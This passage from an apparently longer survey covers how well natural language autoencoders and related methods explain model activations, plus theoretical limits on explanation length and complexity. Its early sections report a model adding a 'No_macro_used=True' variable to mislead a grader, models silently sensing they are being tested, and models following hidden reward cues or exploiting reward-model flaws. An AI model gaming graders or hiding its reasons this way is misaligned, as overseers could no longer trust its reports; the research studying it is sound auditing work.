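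Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions separately, on activations where they knew some of the information to expect. Performance on all five tests improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only a little, so the reconstructor was not relying on exact wording.

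### Content that the model had not mentioned

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and later found such examples in the training data. These examples strongly support the descriptions because they are evidence from outside the autoencoder.

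In another case, Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". Its written output did not mention any intention to mislead, but the descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

In the most systematic experiment, researchers checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 represented a conversation as a safety or ability test. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to being tested. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the share of flagged responses.

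These comparisons show that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the comparisons don't show that this something is a belief about being tested. A state that represented only the artificial style of the prompts would respond in the same way.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

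More generally, a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. In an example from Šekrst and Geld, one clause of a description states that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a second states that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false clause, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

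A false description can still produce an accurate reconstruction if the verbalizer and reconstructor share a code. Suppose a loan model's activation contains two numbers, the first for membership of a minority religion and the second for good repayment. For one applicant, the activation is (1, 0). The verbalizer describes it as "steady repayment history", and the reconstructor has learned to turn that phrase into (1, 0).

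| Description | Reconstructor | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Steady repayment history" | Trained with this verbalizer | (1, 0) | 0 |
| "Minority religion" | Trained with this verbalizer, but never on this phrase | (0, 0) | 1 |
| "Steady repayment history" | Trained separately on ordinary English | (0, 1) | 2 |

The false description gets a perfect score, higher than the true one, but it will lead an auditor to conclude that religion had nothing to do with the decision. A separately trained reconstructor exposes the code, but paraphrasing the description might not. If the original reconstructor treats every phrase about repayment as a sign of religion, a paraphrase such as "always pays on time" works just as well.

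In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in small networks trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. For the details where this happened, changing the wording affected the original reconstructor in 53–89% of cases but a separately trained one in only 8–23%. Both reconstructors still depended on the true claims, so the separate one was not simply worse.

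The codes are less likely to be a problem in the large autoencoders, which start from readable summaries. Dingeto found a different weakness in a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When 1,517 specific claims were changed one at a time, only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it mostly reflects the general subject of a text and is weak evidence that any particular detail is right.

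One good reply to the objection is an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random change did. The edit did not name any number, so the altered words seem to have captured something that influenced the choice.

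Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice but not that it was a belief about rewards, since it could equally have represented an instruction. For an auditor asking whether a cue influenced a decision, the effect matters more than whether the state counts as a belief. The better reason for caution is that the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear when the researchers tested the public version of the model.

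### How much of the text is made up

Descriptions often contain details that are not in the input. One source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the activation correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how common confabulation is in these descriptions. A judge model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the source text. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic has released for open models, the source contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. The descriptions were still useful, since another model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the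 text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time.

The confabulation figures come from comparing each description with the text, not with the activation. If a description correctly reported that a model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the judge could still count the claim as unsupported, because the word had not yet appeared. Invented names are less likely to be accurate reports of this kind.

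Better reconstruction does not seem to reduce false or unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. On average, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Šekrst and Geld note that this test covered only claims about the input text, so it does not measure the accuracy of claims about what the model was doing.

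Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes over specific details, and giving more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several tokens. Their tests on claims about the text support both rules. A recurring theme can still be wrong, though, because the same verbalizer writes all the descriptions and can repeat a mistake.

### Whether the text just repeats the input

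An auditor who already has the loan application would learn nothing new from a verbalizer that only restated the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model shown the whole input would probably do well on their five tests. Descriptions also sometimes quote sentences from the input.

The best evidence against this worry comes from models that received identical text. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used lightly fine-tuned copies of four open models. Each copy was trained to hint at one secret word, "moon", "ship" or "snow", without ever writing it. The researchers gave the copies the same prompts, which contained none of the three words, and used the verbalizers trained for the original models to describe the copies' activations. A copy's own secret word appeared in the descriptions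 at 12–25% of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

The input was the same, so a verbalizer that depended only on the input could not have produced this difference. The verbalizer also could not have learned the secrets in training, because its training did not include these copies. The result establishes that some of the text comes from the model's internal state, but it does not show that the rest of each description is accurate.

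Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the comparison more direct. For the same prompt, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned copy's and gave the difference to the verbalizer. The resulting descriptions revealed the secret word for most copies, and the most informative tokens came before the user's question. In another test, they added and subtracted activations to form analogies such as king − man + woman. At the most informative position, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word, while almost none named the subtracted one.

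A loan auditor could also use subtraction, by taking two versions of an application that differ only in a sentence about religion and subtracting one activation from the other. The auditor could then check whether the description of the difference mentions religion or something broader, such as foreignness. Such differences may be harder to describe accurately than whole activations. In Li and colleagues' best-known comparison, where Llama-3.1-8B described its own activations, the descriptions scored 32.0 for differences between paired inputs and 49.7 for whole activations.

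### Repairs proposed in 2026

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task because the usual reward can miss some informative descriptions. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of these, but the remaining two still average to zero. A reconstructor that must guess a single point of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gets no credit for it.

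Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" helps settle which is right. The verbalizer therefore gets credit for narrowing down the possibilities. Unsupported claims became less common in all three models:

| Model | Usual reconstruction | Flow-NLA |
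|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions were about as useful as before, so this is an improvement. But most claims remained unsupported, and the new reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead. His method, RECAP, adds linear classifiers during the target's training so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations. An auditor can then use a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to check a description's claims about those facts. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. When Dingeto edited descriptions to contain false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still detected the false claims with an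 AUC of 0.95, whereas without RECAP it did no better than chance.

This check is much stronger than a reconstruction score, but someone has to choose the facts in advance, so it would not help with a cue that nobody suspects. It also requires training the model further, which makes it less useful for auditing a classifier that a bank already uses.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to try to recover the original text from an activation, and another to answer questions using only the recovered text. An auditor can then see whether a wrong answer arose because the first model recovered the text poorly or because the second misread it. The method beat the strongest rival by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about the gist and 9.3 on questions about details, though Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with natural language autoencoders.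 Because the method aims to recover the input, it is better suited to showing what information an activation retains than to revealing an unspoken reason for a decision.

Šekrst and Geld suggest that researchers reporting descriptions separate the clauses that identify a state from those that describe its role, and mark each claim about a role as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. The reconstructor makes such tests easier, because a researcher can edit the claim, rebuild the activation and see whether the difference has the predicted effect on the model. This way of reporting would stop readers from treating a good reconstruction score as evidence for every clause, though it would not make the descriptions more accurate.

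### What a true description leaves out

Even a description without errors can omit the cue that matters to the decision. The reconstruction error depends on how large each part of the activation is, not on how much it affects the decision. In an activation of length 1, leaving out a component of size 0.05 adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the squared error, but a later layer could multiply that component by 20 and make it determine the decision. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model cannot put some of its information into words. The property that reveals a patient's race in an X-ray is a plausible example, since people have no words for it either.

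Even a complete description of an activation would not explain how the model computed it. If the description mentions an applicant's religion, the model might have got this from a direct statement, a name or the college they attended. The two small networks that detect equal inputs have the same problem, because "the inputs are equal" correctly describes the output of both.

Nor does the description show what later layers do with the information. Suppose an activation has a debt component of 0.8 and a religion component of 0.6, and two models refuse any application that scores above 0.7:

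| Model | Refusal score | Score for this applicant | Score with religion set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses debt only | debt | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Uses both | 0.4 × debt + 0.8 × religion | 0.80 | 0.32 |

"High debt and a minority religion" accurately describes the activation in both models. Both models refuse the applicant, but only the one that uses both components would have approved the applicant if the religion component had been removed.

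Each autoencoder also covers just one layer, and the choice of layer can change what it reveals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An autoencoder just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that referred to these flaws as a known phenomenon. Descriptions from another autoencoder, two-thirds of the way through, mentioned individual habits but not what connected them. Computation also limits how many positions can be described, because each description can run to about 500 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues found that on three of four datasets, describing a well-chosen 5% of positions kept at least 95.8% of the success rate of describing them all. It kept only 81.3% on the fourth, where the evidence was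 spread over the whole conversation.

An auditor could test whether religion affected a loan refusal by removing any mention of it from the description, rebuilding the activation and checking whether the decision changes. A change would be good evidence that religion mattered, but no change would be hard to interpret, because religion might have played no part or the auditor might have edited the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change the rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 had planned for a couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse". Adding the difference between the two rebuilt activations worked about half the time, while replacing the activation outright had no effect. Replacement did work in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

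## How long an accurate explanation must be

Even an accurate description of an activation can omit the cue that decided the case. A longer description could include more, but one too long to read is no use. It is easy to prove that any text from which a reader can recover all of a classifier's decisions must have some minimum length, but much harder to calculate that minimum for a particular loan model.

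### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function *f*, written K(*f*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A program for "output 1 exactly when A and B are equal" takes one line, while a program that reproduces a million coin flips almost always has to contain the whole list. The choice of programming language changes K(*f*) by at most the length of a translator between the languages.

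Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to derive limits on explanations. The basic argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a reader can work out the classifier's decision on every input from an explanation E.
2. The reader follows some rules to get from the text to a decision. Write these rules as a program R.
3. R and E together are a program that computes *f*.
4. No program for *f* is shorter than K(*f*), so the length of E plus the length of R is at least K(*f*).

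An explanation that is right about every input therefore cannot be shorter than the shortest program for the function, apart from a fixed allowance for the rules used to read the explanation. If the function has a short program, that program is a short and perfect explanation. This makes Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation precise, but in terms of the function rather than the network that computes it.

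The allowance for reading rules can be very large. Suppose a model refuses every application written in an informal tone. A program that recognises informal prose might need millions of numbers, but a person understands "it refuses informal applications" at once because their knowledge of English, which is part of R, already includes the concept. The limit therefore restricts only what the explanation must add to the reader's knowledge. A phrase is enough to explain a cue with a familiar name, but an explanation of whatever reveals a patient's race in a chest X-ray would have to teach the reader how to detect it.

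No program can compute K(*f*) for every function *f*. Finding a short program for a classifier proves that K(*f*) is at most that program's length, but there is no general way to prove that no shorter program exists. There is therefore a lower limit on the length of an accurate explanation of a given large classifier, but its value is unknown.

### Many weights, simple function

The number of weights in a network sets only an upper limit on the complexity of its function. The weights, together with the software that runs them, are one program for the function, and a much shorter one may exist. For example, adding a billion units to the small network that detects equal inputs, and multiplying their outputs by zero, would make the file far larger without changing the function.

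Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) give a less artificial example in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each has 8,320 weights. On average they are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences, so the sentence "it returns the largest of the four numbers" predicts nearly everything they do. A perfect explanation would also have to account for the errors, which an average network makes on about 13,400 sequences.

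### Allowing some errors

An explanation that may contain errors can be shorter. There are eight ways to label three inputs with 0 or 1, so an exact explanation needs three bits to specify which labeling is correct. If the explanation may be wrong about one input, one bit is enough. It gives the more common label, and the reader assumes all three inputs have it.

The same counting works for *n* inputs. Let *e* be the share of inputs on which the explanation may be wrong, up to one half. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ texts of at most *k* bits, and each is accurate enough for at most 2 to the power *n*H(*e*) labellings, where H is the binary entropy:

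H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

There are 2ⁿ labellings in total. For the texts to cover most of them, *k* has to be about

*n*(1 − H(*e*))

With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible loan applications. For a typical random labelling of a million inputs, the formula gives:

| Errors allowed | H(*e*) | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 919,000 |
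| 10% | 0.469 | 531,000 |
| 25% | 0.811 | 189,000 |
| 40% | 0.971 | 29,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |

The limit is sharp. Texts at least 21 bits shorter than the limit are accurate enough for fewer than one labelling in a million.

A simple way to keep errors to 10% is to list 800,000 of the answers and give the more common label for the other 200,000, which is wrong for at most 100,000 of them. This method uses more bits than the 531,000 in the table, so a more efficient code could be shorter. The method also refutes a stronger claim in Rao's paper, that explanations of a random function have an error rate of at least 25% unless they are almost as long as the full list.

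### Why trained classifiers are not random

A trained classifier's decisions must have a description much shorter than a list of them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰⁰ possible 200-word applications. A random labelling of these would take 10⁸⁰⁰ bits to describe, because it has no pattern that could shorten the description. A model with 7 billion weights of 8 bits each has only 56 billion bits. This argument is weaker for a limited set of inputs, since 56 billion bits could easily store a million arbitrary labels.

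Accuracy on new cases is further evidence that the model is using a pattern. If repayment were unrelated to the application, no model could reliably predict it for applicants outside its training data.

Rao adds that if a score changes slowly as the inputs change, one can approximate it by dividing the input space into small boxes and recording one value for each. Ten slices per feature make 100 boxes for two features but 10 billion for ten, and Rao concludes that models with many features are especially hard to explain. However, the number of boxes is only an upper limit on how long an explanation must be. A weighted sum of ten features can change just as slowly, and ten weights describe it completely. Real data may also occupy very few of the boxes. Rao notes that if data with 1,000 features lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the number of boxes grows with an exponent of 10 instead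 of 1,000.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random weights, and all learned to attend to larger numbers and copy them. This is direct evidence that training can produce simple functions. But it is weak evidence about large language models, because the networks were tiny and the task had a simple solution.

A function can be far from random and still be too complex to explain in full. Compressing the 56 billion bits a hundredfold would leave 560 million. Suzuki and Wang (2026) estimate in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that a person reading English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, the compressed version would take about seven weeks to read without sleep, even if it were as easy to read as English.

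### Accuracy in a complicated world

Suzuki and Wang connect the length of a perfect explanation to how well the model predicts. Let *x* be an input, *y* the true outcome and Q(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model gives to that outcome. Let ℓ be the length in bits of an explanation from which a reader can compute the model's probabilities. C(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *y* when given *x*. They prove that

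−log₂ Q(*y*|*x*) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(*y*|*x*) + *c*

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the outcome. The first term is the prediction loss. It is zero if the model was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave the true outcome a probability of one half, and 3 bits if it gave it one eighth.

The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints the outcome *y*. A reader who can compute the model's probabilities can assign shorter codes to likelier outcomes, so that *y* takes about −log₂ Q(*y*|*x*) bits. The explanation followed by this code is enough to print *y*, so the two together cannot be much shorter than C(*y*|*x*). The logarithm of ℓ accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

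For one yes-or-no decision, the inequality puts almost no limit on how short an explanation can be. "Print 1" is a very short program, so C(*y*|*x*) is tiny whatever the application contains. Because the constant *c* is negative, even an empty explanation can satisfy the inequality.

It gains force when *x* is a batch of a million applications and *y* is the list of their million outcomes. C(*y*|*x*) can then be as large as a million bits. Leaving out the constant and the small logarithm, three invented cases give:

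| How outcomes depend on applications | C(*y*\|*x*) | Model's total loss | Minimum explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a short rule that the model has learned | 1,000 bits | 0 | 1,000 bits |
| By a complicated pattern that it has partly learned | 600,000 bits | 400,000 bits | 200,000 bits |
| Not at all | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 0 |

Defaults caused by unforeseeable accidents do not require a longer explanation, because they add about as much to the loss as to C(*y*|*x*). Suzuki and Wang point out that if entropy, the usual statistical measure of uncertainty, replaced C(*y*|*x*), the inequality would imply nothing about length. A long explanation is necessary only when the world contains a complicated pattern that the model has learned.

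Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can compute C(*y*|*x*) for a realistic task. They hypothesize that tasks such as writing text are complex in this sense, because computers did them poorly before large models arrived. That seems plausible for language, but it is less obvious that predicting reoffending is complex, given how well Rudin's three rules predict rearrest.

Another weakness is the constant, which in the proof grows with the length of the program that interprets the explanation. This program can be short when the explanation is in a formal language, but an explanation in English has to be interpreted by a person or a language model, and the constant could then run to billions of bits and cancel out the other terms. The result is therefore much stronger for formal explanations than for English ones.

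Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations of AI will always be incomplete. Their theorem supports this for explanations that must reproduce the model's exact probabilities, and they leave explanations with errors to future work. Rao makes the stronger claim that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. But Rao's proof shows only that a simple explanation of a complex model is wrong about at least one input, and one error among 10⁸⁰⁰ possible applications would be negligible.

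Both arguments concern behavioural faithfulness. Suzuki and Wang note that theirs also covers the model's internal activations if one counts these as part of its output. An explanation must then recover the activations as well as the decisions, so the minimum length may rise but cannot fall by more than a small constant.

### A program that prints itself

It may seem impossible for a model to explain itself completely, since it would have to contain a full description of itself along with everything else it does. Self-reference is no barrier, however, as this instruction shows:

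Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction produces an exact copy of it, because the same words serve as both the instruction and the material to copy. Programmers can use this trick in any ordinary programming language and add it to a larger program, so a bank could build a classifier with a button that prints its complete code. This does not mean a trained language model can recite its weights when asked.

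The printout would be perfectly faithful to the model's decisions and steps, but it would not summarise them. At 4 billion bits a year, 56 billion bits would take 14 years of continuous reading. For comparison, the world record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. Suzuki and Wang likewise treat published code and weights as a complete explanation that nobody can read.

A summary the model writes is subject to the same length limit as one an outside observer writes. But this limit does not account for the omissions in the loan and hint experiments. Picking out one cue from a list of a million takes only 20 bits, less than three typed characters, so Claude Sonnet 4 could easily have mentioned religion when it explained its loan decisions.

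### One region or one cue

An applicant usually wants to understand one decision and perhaps a few alternatives. If a region contains 100 possible inputs, listing the classifier's yes-or-no decisions for them takes 100 bits, however complex the classifier is elsewhere.

In a region where the score changes slowly, the explanation can be shorter still. If an applicant's score is 0.3 above the cut-off and can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, then "approved" is correct for every input less than 3 units away. Rao proves a result of this kind for regions small enough that every input gets the same answer. Rao also claims that explanations of larger regions are almost as short, but the proof divides the region into many parts without counting the space needed to store an answer for each.

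Local explanations can also cover the network's internal parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that use neural network verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a region of inputs. On image classifiers, these circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits found by standard methods. Like a certified gradient, though, each guarantee holds only within its region.

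Local explanations can be short even if a global one must be long. If a bank sent every possible applicant a short, accurate letter, the letters together would explain the whole classifier. The global limit would therefore apply to the full collection, but each applicant would have to read only one letter.

An accurate explanation of a single cue can also be short. "The sentence about religion raises the score by 0.05" could be exactly true of a very complicated model. It does not identify the applicants whose decisions would change, since that depends on how close each is to the cut-off, but anyone who can run the model can check. A cue's effect may also vary irregularly with the other features, in which case a full description of it could be as long as a description of the whole model. "It changes 4% of decisions" would still be a short summary. If 100 of 2,500 decisions change without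 any pattern, listing them adds only about 600 bits.

### Accepting a known error

Functions that have no short perfect explanation can differ greatly in how well a short text approximates them. For example, a one-line rule for labelling a million inputs, with 10,000 random exceptions, takes about 81,000 bits to explain perfectly, nearly all of them to list the exceptions. The rule alone is 99% accurate, while a random labelling of the same inputs takes 919,000 bits to explain with that accuracy.

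In a related result, Suzuki and Wang prove that the exact probabilities of outcomes can require an arbitrarily long description even when a much shorter one predicts the outcomes almost as well as possible. High complexity is therefore not evidence that every short explanation is badly wrong.

An explanation can leave out an important cue and still have a low error rate, just as it can still have a good simulatability score. Suppose a sentence about religion changes the decision in 4% of pairs of applications that are otherwise identical. An explanation that ignores the sentence but is otherwise perfect would be wrong about one application in each of those pairs, so its error rate would be only 2%. A separate error limit for pairs that differ only in a sensitive feature would prevent this, and the explanation might need just one more sentence to meet it.

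The error also has to be known, and it is difficult to determine in language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed guaranteed upper limits on how far a readable substitute can depart from one layer of a language model. Each limit covers a region around the layer's activations for one sentence and its variants with synonyms. Taking these limits into account when training a substitute for a layer of GPT-2, an early language model, lowered them by about 90%.

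However, only two or three of the substitute's 20 strongest features were certain to remain among the strongest throughout the region. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the sentences when one word was replaced by a synonym. The verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model, so the combined error across all layers is unknown.

### Long explanations that people can consult

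People often use texts too long to read in full, such as dictionaries and legal codes. A decision tree with about a million end points can classify any applicant with 20 yes-or-no questions. Writing out the whole tree would take tens of millions of bits, by Rao's estimate of how a tree's length grows with its size. But applicants have to read only their own 20 questions, and a computer can search the rest for any mention of religion.

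Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long explanation might be readable if it is regular. They answer that a very short program can replace a regular text, such as "01" repeated a million times, so their theorem, which rules out a short explanation, also rules out a long but regular one. This is correct for repetition, but it does not apply to the tree, which may be impossible to compress and still be easy to consult. They also assume that an excessively long explanation is uninterpretable whatever it contains. That is reasonable for someone who wants to understand the entire model, but not for someone with a question about one refusal.

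A tree is useful only if people can understand its questions. The applicant learns very little from being told whether a weighted sum of 4,000 activations exceeds 0.7. Organizing an explanation as a tree can therefore solve the problem of length, but it doesn't provide names for cues that lack them.

### Understanding that shortens a proof

Gross and colleagues tested whether understanding a network's mechanism can shorten a proof of a lower limit on its accuracy. The correct answer is always the largest number, so the same limit applies to how often the explanation "it returns the largest number" is right about the network. They measured a proof's length by the arithmetic needed to check it, which differs from the length of an explanation but allows a similar comparison.

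| Proof | Understanding used | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths and how attention combines numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention increases with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't harm the result more than the worst of them would alone.

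The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking all these combinations, and some treat attention as depending only on a number's size. This describes the networks well, because the size-dependent part of the attention calculation is about 620 times stronger than the next part. But the proof has to allow for the worst case in everything it leaves out, so the accuracy it guarantees is far below the true accuracy, and in some versions fell to 0.0003%.

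For several types of sub-cubic proof, proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees for networks whose attention more closely matched the simple description. This is good evidence that how much a proof can be shortened depends on how faithful the description is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation because they favor both accuracy and simplicity. Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes clock arithmetic. A more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length.

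These methods do not yet work for large models, because worst-case errors accumulate. If each layer can double the error it receives, 20 layers can multiply it by about a million. In the actual network the errors may largely cancel, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation that people could understand.

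*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to generate the proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features shared by all layers of a network. On a small story-writing model, the method gave meaningful limits for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model. A major source of error is that the proof attributes each neuron's activity to one feature, but the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total feature input. A training penalty raised this share to 80% but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 20%.

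## How hard an explanation is to find and check

A short, accurate explanation can still be impractical to obtain. Someone has to find it among a huge number of candidates and then check that it is correct, and for a neural network both steps can take too long.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. For yes-or-no features, it is the same as a perfect anchor. Suppose a classifier returns the majority of five bits and the input is 11100. The output is 1, and the first three bits are a sufficient reason because three 1s are a majority. No two bits are enough, because the other three could all be 0.

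Without using any facts about majority votes, a program could find this answer by trying all 2⁵, or 32, sets of bits. With 50 features there are 2⁵⁰ sets, about 10¹⁵, and listing them at a million per second would take 36 years. The program would also have to check each set. If a set fixes 10 of the features, the other 40 can take about a trillion combinations of values, and a single combination that changes the decision disqualifies the set.

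For a majority vote, the shortcut is to pick any three of the 1s. Complexity theory is the study of which problems have shortcuts. An algorithm is considered efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, as Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) explain in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. P is the class of problems that have an efficient algorithm. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku. An efficient algorithm for any one of the hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete problems, could be used to solve every other problem in NP efficiently. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproved.

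### Linear models, trees and networks

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard four questions are for three kinds of classifier with yes-or-no features:

| Question about a decision | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few features must change to flip it? | P | P | NP-complete |
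| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How small is the smallest sufficient reason? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If only some features are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

In coNP, "no" answers are easy to check. For example, one counterexample refutes a claimed sufficient reason. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an NP search could solve with access to an instant solver for NP problems. Finding a network's smallest sufficient reason belongs there because checking each candidate set requires its own search for counterexamples. #P is the counting version of NP, and researchers believe it is even harder.

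Linear models are easy to explain because one can rank the features by how strongly their current values support the decision. The top *k* features are the best *k* to hold fixed, and one calculation with all the others set to the values least favorable to the decision shows whether those *k* are enough to guarantee it. A majority vote is a linear model, so this shortcut works for it.

Explanations of a network's decisions are hard to check because ReLU units can act as logic gates. If A and B are bits, ReLU(1 − A) computes "not A" and ReLU(A + B − 1) computes "A and B". A network can therefore output 1 exactly when its input solves a given logic puzzle. If an input doesn't solve the puzzle, the network outputs 0. That output is guaranteed with no features held fixed if and only if the puzzle has no solution, so even checking whether the empty set is a sufficient reason can be as hard as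 solving the puzzle.

People can read a decision tree, and the answers along an applicant's path through it are always a sufficient reason for the decision. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still hard.

Explaining a network's decision can also take little computation if the explanation doesn't have to be the smallest possible. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) explains why a network made a decision by giving a region of inputs that the network processes in the same way, with the same units switched on. A single run of the network identifies the region, and solving one small optimisation problem per neuron removes the redundant boundaries. To explain why the network didn't make the other decision, the method searches neighbouring regions until it reaches one with that decision, which in the worst case takes about 2ⁿ steps for *n* neurons.

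An auditor may care less about the smallest reason than about whether a cue, such as a sentence about religion, belongs to any sufficient reason that has no superfluous features. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) shows that this question is in P for decision trees and in Σ₂ᵖ for networks. The network result is only an upper bound on difficulty, but a small example shows that the question can be as hard as an NP-complete problem. Suppose a network approves only the applications that contain a certain sentence and solve a logic puzzle in their other fields, and it refuses one without the sentence. If the puzzle has a solution, the missing sentence is a sufficient reason for the refusal. If the puzzle has no solution, the network refuses every application, so the sentence is irrelevant.

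Two runs of the model are enough to find out whether adding the sentence would have reversed this particular refusal. The auditor's question is hard because a reason must hold whatever the other features are.

### Reasons that usually hold

That requirement is also too strict for text. Almost any loan application would get a different answer if a sentence outside the chosen features were changed to say that the applicant had withdrawn it, so a strict sufficient reason might have to include nearly every word. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies a looser version, in which the chosen features must give the same decision with probability at least *δ* when the rest are random. In the majority vote, fixing the first two bits of 11100 gives the output 1 in seven of the eight cases, so two bits are enough if *δ* is 0.85.

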